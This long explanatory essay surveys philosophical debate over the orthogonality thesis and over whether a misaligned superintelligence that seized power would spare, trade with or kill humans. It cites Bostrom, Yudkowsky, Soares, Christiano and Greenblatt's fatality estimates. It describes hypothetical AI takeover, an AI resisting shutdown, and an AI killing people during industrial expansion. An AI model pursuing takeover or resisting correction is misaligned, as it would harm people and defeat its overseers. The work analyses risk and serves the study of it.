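Bostrom did not rely on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI could have other desires strong enough to override them, or it could become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even work so differently from people that it had nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, as skill at achieving goals, makes these claims fairly easy to defend, because an AI could have that skill and lack whatever else it takes to grasp a moral truth fully.

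In this weak form, the thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also states a strong form, in which having an intelligent agent pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal. He imagines aliens who pay a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip, and argues that people would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them. The example shows that a capable mind can plan for paperclips when it has a reason to, but not that any realistic way of building AI would produce a mind that wanted them for their own sake.

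*The Obliqueness Thesis* raises a similar doubt about the words "in principle" in Bostrom's definition, since every pairing of intelligence and goal might be possible even if some are much more natural and likely than others. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, the usual arguments support only the very weak claim that almost every pairing is possible. That claim is enough to refute the view that a superintelligence must be good. But it would still be true if 99 out of 100 attempts to build a superintelligence produced one that cared about people, so we can't use it to judge how worried to be.

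Dung finds some evidence about likelihood in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. Researchers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could also produce the wide range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would have.

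The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that moral and factual learning depend on each other, partly because of research on the mental deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard to remove sensitivity to moral considerations from a highly capable AI without damaging its other abilities. Dung answers that the AI could have this moral ability without caring about acting on it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the thesis more directly. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a good reason to expect an evolved mind to value something, but these values serve the organism that has them. An AI that valued its own survival in this way might be more dangerous to people than one that didn't.

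### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a superintelligence could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They argue that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. An AI would need general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, to escape control. But the orthogonality thesis, they say, is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal. They argue that an AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and give up the bad ones.

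Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it resists being switched off, and it may even decide to kill all humans to improve its chances of winning. Yet it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the program could have the earlier thoughts but not this one. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

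Häggström replies that the AI could consider such a thought and reject it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, an AI that cares only about Go would reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility if the number of games it wins stays the same, because the utility is exactly zero by its own measure.

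As Bostrom had argued, a paperclip maximiser would normally refuse to change its goal because that would mean fewer paperclips. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips than refusing would.

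One of Müller and Cannon's comparisons supports Häggström's argument. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who may see that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. The general takes a much wider view, but she still wants to win the war. An AI could likewise take into account things far beyond the Go board, such as power stations and human opponents, without considering whether it should care about Go.

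When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent maximiser couldn't move beyond paperclips, Häggström replied that an AI that did so had never been a true paperclip maximiser. He admits that this reply has a gap. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what is in dispute. People often seem not to have one. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives that nobody revises, such as those for food and oxygen, but hunger strikers do at least override their hunger for a cause.

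An AI with less settled goals might therefore change them after reflection. That alone wouldn't make it safe, because people have reasoned their way into fanaticism as well as out of it. Müller and Cannon also need a reason to expect reflection to lead to concern for people. One such reason would be the existence of moral truths that motivate whoever discovers them. They accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage.

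### Petersen's superethical machine

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to explain what could guide an AI's goals without assuming that moral truths motivate by themselves. He starts from the vagueness of goals. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips in a computer simulation. Programmers couldn't settle every such case in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal was. Learning requires a standard, but any standard that could correct a final goal seems to be the real final goal. Petersen's solution is coherence, the requirement that an agent's beliefs and aims fit together. For example, a goal that both demands and forbids clips under 20 nanometres long is incoherent. He thinks coherence can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

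Petersen then extends coherence over time, because a coherent plan needs an agent's later selves to cooperate. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on future Tuesdays. Bostrom thought that such a man could be irrational and still highly intelligent. Petersen borrows a reply from the philosopher Sharon Street, whose version of this person is called Hortense. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to find a way to stop her future self from doing so.

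Petersen argues that there is no sharp line between a later self and a descendant for software that can copy and rewrite itself, so such an AI would want its goals to fit those of all its successors. It would also consider its designers' goals, because its own came from them. An AI built to make paperclips would ask why its designers wanted them and settle on making useful ones, which requires people who use paper. If the designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge, the AI would see no sharp line between her goals and other people's, and would try to make all of them cohere. Petersen thinks that forming one's own goals in this way is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

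The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the backward one, from the AI to its designers. An AI has a use for its successors because they can carry out its goals, whereas its designers' aims only helped to cause those goals. An early version of Petersen's idea appears in the comments below the LessWrong summary of Chalmers. A reply there objects that evolution made people value friendship, but that this gives nobody a reason to care what the "agents" in their causal past cared about. People who know that evolution favoured having many children still use contraception. Petersen could answer that the designers' intentions are the best evidence of what a vague goal means. That is true if the AI wants to do what its designers meant, but giving it that desire is the hardest part of the problem.

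An AI could take its designers' meaning seriously and still act against human welfare. Petersen discusses a learning method in which an AI averages over the possible readings of its goal. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to the reading that any bent wire counts as a paperclip, and a 10% chance to the reading that only useful clips count. Turning the world into wire would make a billion clips on the first reading and none on the second, for a weighted average of 900 million. Leaving people alone and supplying their offices would make a million on either reading. If a clip is worth the same on both readings, the AI would turn the world into wire unless it was more than 99.9% sure that only useful clips counted.

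Coherence may not favour kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also admits that his argument fails for goals simple enough to need no learning. He writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if someone specified a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size.

He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be superethical at about 30%, because each of his claims was plausible but it was much less plausible that all of them were true. For comparison, six independent steps with an 80% chance each would have about a 26% chance of all being true. Given the problems with the backward step, 30% seems too high.

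*Value convergence through rational inquiry* proposes testing a related idea on AI models by checking whether their values converge when they investigate what the words in their goals mean. The results would be hard to interpret, because models that learned from the same human writing might agree for that reason alone.

### When morality does not favour people

Even if all three premises are true, the AI would do whatever morality requires, which might not be good for humans. Häggström notes that if the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence should turn as much matter as it can into "hedonium", Bostrom's name for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Everyone would die, as in the universe of pure pleasure that Bostrom imagined in 1998.

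Some philosophers think that beings with greater mental or emotional capacities have higher moral status. If they are right, according to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), conscious AIs could have a legitimate first claim on scarce resources, even at humanity's expense. *Against Coercion* observes that an AI that followed objective morality would do so "regardless of whether this is what human designers want."

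Müller and Cannon doubt that extinction should be called a "risk" if it were ethically the best outcome, and Dung thinks people probably ought not to resist it in that case. They may be right about the ethics, but the people killed would still be far worse off than under the neutral baseline. A perfectly moral superintelligence could therefore bring extinction instead of an upgrade.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to choose values for a superintelligence that were broader than human welfare. He did not expect it to prove those values, because he thought reason could test rules against a principle but the choice of first principle was in the end nonrational. He first considered maximising happiness, but worried that this might produce one endless wave of ecstasy with no life or intelligence left. So he added growth, meaning an increase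 in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He admitted that a universe run on this "Joyous Growth" would probably not preserve the human race.

Goertzel's solution was to add choice as a third value alongside happiness and growth, which gave "Voluntary Joyous Growth". The AI would respect people's wish to stay human, but only as one consideration among several. When two beings' wishes conflicted, Goertzel sided with the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth. Suppose people get 10 units of happiness and growth from the matter they use, and better minds could get 100 from the same matter. People would keep it only if the AI valued respecting their choice at more than 90 units. Goertzel did not specify how much weight each value should get.

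He didn't put human survival first because he thought a rule like "Don't kill humans" was too specific to last while an AI repeatedly rewrote itself. He expected abstract principles to last longer, especially "attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many different complex systems. This was an intuition, and he said that nobody could seriously explore the question until there were fairly intelligent self-modifying AIs to experiment on. He also thought that a lust for power, once programmed in, would probably persist because it is simple and abstract, so on his account a durable principle isn't necessarily a kind one.

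Häggström later described a similar picture, which he credited to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. As an AI's goals change, they trace a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If there are moral truths that motivate AIs, every path would end at the same point. There might instead be a limited number of end points, and designers would need to start the AI on a path toward a good one.

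Designers who could still choose an AI's values might have to decide between what is best for people and what is best overall. Bostrom proposed a compromise in case pleasure is all that matters: turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but keep the Milky Way, roughly one galaxy in a hundred billion, for humans and other animals. An AI that cared only about maximising pleasure would reject this compromise, because the Milky Way could hold more pleasure without people in it.

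## Whether an AI with slight concern would spare humans, 2022 to 2026

Training might leave an AI slightly fond of people, even if it hasn't discovered any moral truth. In the notation G + wH, the weight w on human welfare would be just above zero, and nearly everything the AI did would serve its other goals. The arguments about paperclips and atoms mostly assume that w is exactly zero. AI safety researchers disagree sharply about how much difference a slightly positive w would make if the AI had already taken over.

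### The price of sparing people

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), started much of the argument with two posts in 2023. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he denied that an AI would automatically value the flourishing of other kinds of beings. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he compared people to horses. Cars put most horses out of work, and many of the horses that remain survive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI might keep people for the same reason, but only if it liked them better than anything it could build from the same matter. Soares thought that giving an AI even a tiny concern for people, one that would last as it grew more capable, was "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

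Paul Christiano objected in comments under both posts. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the gain would come from avoiding delay, since keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI's industry by about a month. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would move out of reach during that month. Christiano added that if AIs advanced as abruptly as Soares and Yudkowsky expected, the delay would be only hours or days, so the AI would give up even less by sparing people on their assumptions than on his.

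Humanity produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano thought that most human societies would pay far more than $100 a year for all sorts of odd goals, such as helping aliens or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. An AI that cared about people even that much would spare them unless it had a stronger reason not to.

Christiano also estimated that if AIs take over, there is about a 50% chance that billions of people die. He put the chance of a takeover at 22%, and the overall chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. Christiano's 50% also includes AIs that care a little about people but kill them anyway, for example in a war with other AIs, so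 it isn't his estimate of how likely an AI is to be indifferent.

By September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano had become much more worried that people would soon lose control of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that "most people could die" if humans permanently lost control of a superintelligence. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported this alongside others' warnings about extinction, but Christiano had not predicted that everyone would die.

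### Would training leave any concern?

Even if sparing humans would take few resources, an AI would do it only if it wanted to. Christiano argued that people are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and that they do care a little about weaker creatures. He thought humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of any weak beings it encountered. He called this "kindness", and found it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less of it. He argued that nothing in training would push hard against such a small amount of kindness, and that AIs learn by imitating people in a setting where being kind to people is usually useful.

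According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky answered that human kindness came from a series of accidents and that an AI would have a different history. People needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of who their relatives were, understood one another through empathy, and had religions that encouraged kindness. Christiano thought the length of this list counted against Yudkowsky's argument, because each item seemed to add some kindness by itself.

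The disagreement is partly about how such causes combine. Suppose there are ten possible sources of kindness, each with an independent 30% chance of appearing in a new kind of mind. If any one of them is enough, the chance of some kindness is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If all ten are needed, the chance is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Christiano's reading, that one is enough, seems closer to how kindness works in people, since plenty of people without religion are kind. But nobody knows whether the sources of kindness in an AI would be as numerous or as likely.

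Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped people's motives before they became very clever, and had little time to remove their kindness afterwards. But developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so they could train away any kindness it had. Christiano replied that this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training.

Oliver Habryka, another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, thought an AI might start out kind and lose that kindness by reflecting on it. He expected that after enough reflection even he might give no special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022. He compared this to people who stopped caring about the gods in the sky and didn't feel cruel, because they no longer believed in them. Someone replied that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself in ways that led to horrifying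 results. Habryka answered that each change would seem fine to the AI and that only humans would be horrified.

A third commenter said he loathed factory farming and would spend much of his own money to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. People who care about animals' suffering often care much less about whether the species continues. An AI with the same attitude toward humans might make sure nobody suffered and still let humanity end.

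### Sunlight and $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky disputed the argument, common among people who want to speed up AI development, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

Yudkowsky worked out what leaving it alone would cost an AI that had surrounded the Sun with energy collectors. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches the Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, intercepts a disc of that light with an area of πR². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

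πR²/4πd² = (R/2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An AI that left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of that is $77.18. Yudkowsky observed that Arnault will not give you $77 just because he has $170 billion.

Yudkowsky later added a clarification because so many readers had taken the comparison for a complete argument that AIs would be heartless. Arnault could certainly spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky wrote that whether he would do so depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his having $170 billion. Even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. He could buy far more than 2.2 billion different things, so he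 would probably never buy any particular one.

An AI that gives no weight to human welfare would not give up even a small amount of resources to spare people. If it gives human welfare some weight, people are more likely to survive when sparing them takes fewer resources. The sunlight calculation therefore refutes the claim that people would be safe merely because the solar system is large. It doesn't contradict Christiano, who argued that an AI would probably give human welfare some weight.

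Yudkowsky made a similar point, starting from how much energy people need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Those 800 gigawatts are about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be less than a twentieth of a cent. An AI that wanted people alive could easily keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system.

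He also considered AIs so easygoing that they would never want all the sunlight. He wrote that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect companies to build ambitious AIs, but they would also consider an AI that killed their customers a failure.

### Greenblatt's estimates

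In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate how many people would die in a takeover. He called the notes speculative and "pretty low-effort", and had first written them because he thought someone else's estimate of the deaths was too low. He defined a takeover as misaligned AIs that no human group controls seizing effectively all power. He excluded cases in which AIs gain that power through deals with people and mostly keep those deals.

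Greenblatt agreed with Soares that AIs with complete power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion. But he put the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%. The AI might care about people a little, or another powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, might reward it for keeping them alive. He estimated a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which left a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI would have a strong enough motive to spare people. He raised this figure slightly because some AIs would care about people a great deal and others might not want rapid industrial expansion.

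How an AI with slight concern for humans would treat them depends on how much of its resources it would use for them. Greenblatt thought that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Putting people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take fewer resources, and scanning their brains and running them as software (uploading) might take about a trillionth. The AI might therefore save people without preserving the Earth.

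An impatient AI could reject even the options for sparing humans that require little sacrifice. If it discounted the future at 10% a year, a month's delay would lose it about 0.8% of everything it valued, or eight million times a billionth of that value. Greenblatt replied that an AI this impatient would have less reason to take over in the first place and would be more open to deals with people. A small motive might also fail if several AIs were racing to build industry and none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never get round to acting on it. He noted that human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work.

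Others thought competition could remove the motive altogether. Eli Tyre argued that if AIs kept building new AIs and competing for resources, those that cared about people would lose out over many generations. Greenblatt answered that an AI could care mostly about its long-run power and slightly about people, compete as hard as any other, and be kind later. This works if people can survive until then, but Greenblatt accepted that in an all-out race, an AI with only a little kindness might not be able to spare the resources for the shelters in time.

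The takeover itself could also kill people. A relatively weak AI might need to kill many people to be sure of winning, and failed attempts could cause pandemics or wars. Human coups usually kill a small share of the population, which Greenblatt took as some evidence that an AI takeover might do the same. Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and other countries to trade with, while an AI might need neither. Greenblatt still thought an AI could often do better by building power gradually, because an early massacre would provoke a stronger response.

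Finally, an AI might want people dead or changed. People feature heavily in AI training, which could give an AI strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. His estimates, which all assume that AIs have taken over, were as follows.

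| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die; 30% of people die on average | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or changed | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people die on average | About 25% |

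The separate chances of extinction add up to about 23%, which he rounded up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the average to about 51%. About half of that average comes from the one-in-four chance that nobody survives, so it does not mean he expected half of humanity to die in a typical takeover.

### A small preference or a small share

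One reader of the notes thought Greenblatt had assumed too quickly that an AI that cared slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples.

Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them could depend on how it values them. Suppose an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy. If it valued humanity as much as a million stars, it would not give up a hundred billion to let people live. But if it set aside a hundred-millionth of its resources for people, however much it had, it would have ten galaxies for them and would spare the Earth.

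Another reader estimated that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort could, in principle, be used as a computer that performs as many operations in a second as all of today's computers could in about three billion years. Sparing humans would therefore take only a tiny share of the available resources, but the AI would forgo an enormous amount of computation.

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant the kind that gives up a small share of its resources, and that this was a natural way to care. He thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people already using some of it. Someone else answered that insensitivity to scale is a human quirk that would make a superintelligence worse at many tasks.

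This objection seems to have had some effect on Greenblatt. In a later comment, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, to about 35%. He also put the chance that an AI would, of its own accord, care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people at about 35%. He thought rewards from other beings were 75% likely to be enough, provided that the AI took such bargains seriously and nobody offered it more for a different outcome. If the bargains failed, people would depend on the AI's own concern, which by his estimate would probably be too slight.

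In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argued that an AI takeover would be more likely to kill almost nobody or almost everyone than a share in between. People would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, so the AI would have to either lose or kill them all. Human defences would hold up to a point and then fail, as hospitals do in a pandemic, and deaths would then rise very quickly. He also compared a takeover to an airliner crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody and many of the rest kill everyone, because few combinations of speed and angle kill about half the passengers.

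Levin gave a 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction, an 8% chance that superintelligence would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. He put expected deaths after a takeover at 89% of people. He didn't show the calculation, but 89% is the result if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and the 8% case kills half of humanity on average ((29 + 4)/37). That would exclude takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which makes the figure much less comparable with Greenblatt's. The airliner comparison is also weaker than it looks, since the Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people and then subsided. But Levin's worry about resistance is reasonable, because an AI that cares about people only slightly might kill them all once they became dangerous to it.

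### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Developers grow AIs through training and don't understand the motives that result, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect those motives to have little to do with what anyone wanted. On the book's website, they answer the title question of *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters."

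Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a concern for people just because its training text mentions one. People do adopt odd preferences from their surroundings, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a human peculiarity, perhaps related to peer pressure. Even if an AI did acquire such a preference, they would not expect it to survive once the AI began to reflect on and change itself.

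Even if a trained AI does care, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would more likely care about something that only resembles human welfare, and weigh that substitute alongside its other goals. During training, the substitute and human welfare may rise and fall together, making the AI look kind. Once the AI can reshape the world, the outcome with the most of the substitute may be terrible for people. In that case, making the AI care more about the substitute could make things worse.

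They illustrate this with an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't think this outcome is plausible, since engineers who could instil all the other values could probably stop the AI and fix the mistake. They find it more realistic that an AI would acquire drives a little like curiosity or conservation. Such an AI might preserve humanity in an edited form it liked better, much as a human conservationist might remove parasites and child-killing mosquitoes from nature.

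They accept that nobody would have to write down every human value, because an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, or would try to achieve if they were wiser. That target would be easier to describe, but they think current training methods are far too crude to hit it.

The argument gives more reason to doubt a wonderful future than to expect universal death. Many things must go right at once for people to flourish. Keeping them alive requires much less, and most AI preferences that involve living people at all would do it. Soares made a very small concession to Christiano on this point in 2023. He wrote that their exchange had moved him somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. He thought the argument gave this outcome at least a one in a thousand chance.

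### How slight concern could be worse than being ignored

In several of the examples in Yudkowsky and Soares's online answer, an AI that wants "free people getting what they want" gives people a tiny share of the universe, and the result is much worse for them than being left alone.

The AI might grant any wish anyone makes, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart so they couldn't kill one another, and let all but the most careful ruin their minds with badly chosen wishes. It might satisfy people's spite and desire for revenge as faithfully as their kinder desires. Soares gave a simpler case in his exchange with Christiano. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether the baby should grow up, and the baby's preferences don't settle that.

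Christiano thought these examples made kindness seem stranger than it is. He argued that if you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. The AI would not need to solve the philosophy of human preferences, he thought, because ordinary respect for someone's autonomy rules out treatment that the person considers as bad as death. Another commenter observed that anyone afraid of harming a weaker species can leave it alone.

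Soares replied that people might never object at the right moment, because they could approve of every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the outset, like a teenager with the power to commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. This is a real problem for an AI that gives people great power, but much less of one for an AI that gives them only a habitable planet and keeps out of their affairs.

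An AI with slight concern might also keep people captive. The online answer describes an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even as people change and those values suit them less. It also describes an AI that digitises everyone to save matter and leaves them to themselves in a simulated world, where the first people to master it become dictators until the stars burn out. The AI does nothing cruel in this second case, but people suffer because they cannot overthrow the dictators themselves and no one outside the simulation cares to do it for them.

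In 1998 Yudkowsky asked whether superintelligences would upgrade people by force. Greenblatt's definition of death includes changes made without informed consent if the person would consider them about as bad as dying, or if they produce an extremely different person. One example is an AI that rewires people's brains so that everyone strongly approves of it. He did not count a forced upload as a death if the person would be content with it after reflection.

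The definition of death can change the totals a great deal. Suppose an AI uploads everyone against their will, and 80% are content with it on reflection. By Greenblatt's definition, 20% of people have died, but someone who thinks that destroying the body is death would say that everyone has. One reader pointed out that many religious people who expect their souls to live on would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than dying. An AI could satisfy a weak preference for having people around with even fewer resources by keeping something that only resembled them, as a plush toy can stand in for a pet.

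The worst case is lasting suffering. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI that could pick up a trillionth part of concern for weak beings from human culture couldn't also pick up a trillionth part of the pleasure people take in an enemy's pain, or in having power over others. The commenter thought he might prefer that a misaligned AI killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in a footnote that an AI that absorbed its preferences from human writing would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless training somehow favoured the things people speak of fondly.

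Christiano thought spite much less likely than kindness, because spite would not help an AI in training. An AI might threaten people to get its way, but it would have no reason to keep being cruel once it had won. He also doubted that most of the risk of extreme suffering came from misaligned AI. Greenblatt thought that an AI that carried out threats would probably cause outcomes worse than death. He included threats among the active motives that he gave an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

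Yudkowsky and Soares gave no probabilities for their examples and said the examples were not predictions. They expect the AI never to care about people, or to care in some much weirder way. Although they describe these fates the most vividly, they think them unlikely because they expect everyone to be dead. Greenblatt and Christiano think slight concern is much more likely, so they have more reason to worry about the forms it might take.

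Neither side gave a separate probability for lasting suffering, though even a small one could matter. Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a 45% chance of leaving people about as well off as before, and a 5% chance of causing lasting suffering that people would consider ten times as bad as dying. If death counts as −1, death and suffering each contribute −0.5 to the expected value.

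## Whether an AI would gain by dealing with humans, 2022 to 2026

An AI that gave human welfare no weight might still treat people well if that served its other goals, just as shopkeepers are polite to customers they don't care about. In the notation G + wH, w would be zero, but G would be higher with people around. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would benefit from people in this way, and for how long.

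### What comparative advantage leaves out

The usual argument for trade is the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Under this theory, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrated it with two imaginary countries in the same essay as his sunlight calculation. In Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours to make and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. Freedonia is faster at both, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5.

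Suppose two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. If Freedonia were an AI and Sylvania were humanity, both would seem to have a reason to keep the peace.

But the arithmetic of comparative advantage shows only that both parties do better by trading than by having no dealings with each other. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that Ricardo's countries own themselves and can refuse a deal that makes them worse off. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want an efficient division of labour, but the Portuguese could no longer refuse, and their welfare would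 depend on what he wanted.

Trade saves Freedonia only 1 hour. If it could conquer Sylvania with 3 hours of effort and then save 10 by running its own machines on Sylvania's land, it would gain 7 hours. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on.

People could also starve while the AI respected their property. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage implies there would be useful work for humans, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If a machine can do a day's human work for $2 of electricity, no employer will pay a person much more than $2 for it, and someone whose food costs $5 a day can't live on that wage. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though they also have a comparative advantage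 in something.

Human help might even have negative value to an AI. A commenter on the essay about horses asked how much you should charge a toddler who offers to make your dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. After supervising the toddler and throwing away the mistakes, you might have been better off cooking it yourself.

Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them. According to one commenter, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since recovered to about 6.65 million. Some economists answer that horses couldn't own engines or learn to use them, whereas people own the AIs and might spend the profits on things they prefer to get from other people. This is a good reason to expect humans to do better than horses, as long as the AIs keep respecting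 human property.

In one simple model, wages hold steady only if technology that makes human workers more productive improves at least a third as fast as technology that replaces them. If the technology that replaces workers improved by 10% a year, human productivity would have to grow by more than 3% a year, but it usually grows by 1 or 2%.

### Ants and dogs

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. The researcher Katja Grace (2023) agreed that we don't, but thought most people were wrong about why, since ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending small cracks and keeping other insects off crops.

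Grace roughly estimated what it would cost to pay ants to sweep a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day. That much sugar would cost $3, so $5 might be enough to lure them away from foraging. A colony that strips an animal carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams of meat a day, which is more than the crumbs on the cafeteria floor. The ants could therefore do the job for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

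We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, and an ant may not be able to keep a commitment for five minutes. Even a simple deal would be worth having, such as giving the ants a plate of honey in the garden if they all leave the house. A superintelligence could easily explain such a deal to people. Grace admitted that the comparison is less encouraging in another way, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while AIs will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do.

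Being able to communicate may not be enough either. Dogs understand commands and rewards, but their owners choose the rewards, and breeders who want better dogs breed them. An AI that could build or breed better workers than present-day humans might treat people much as we treat dogs. People could be comfortable, as many dogs are, but they would have no say in how they were treated.

### Rulers and subjects

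Human rulers have often been far stronger than their subjects and have still left them enough to live on. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applied economists' theories of such rulers to an AI that places no value on human welfare and wants zinc that people own. The AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it if a government can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it.

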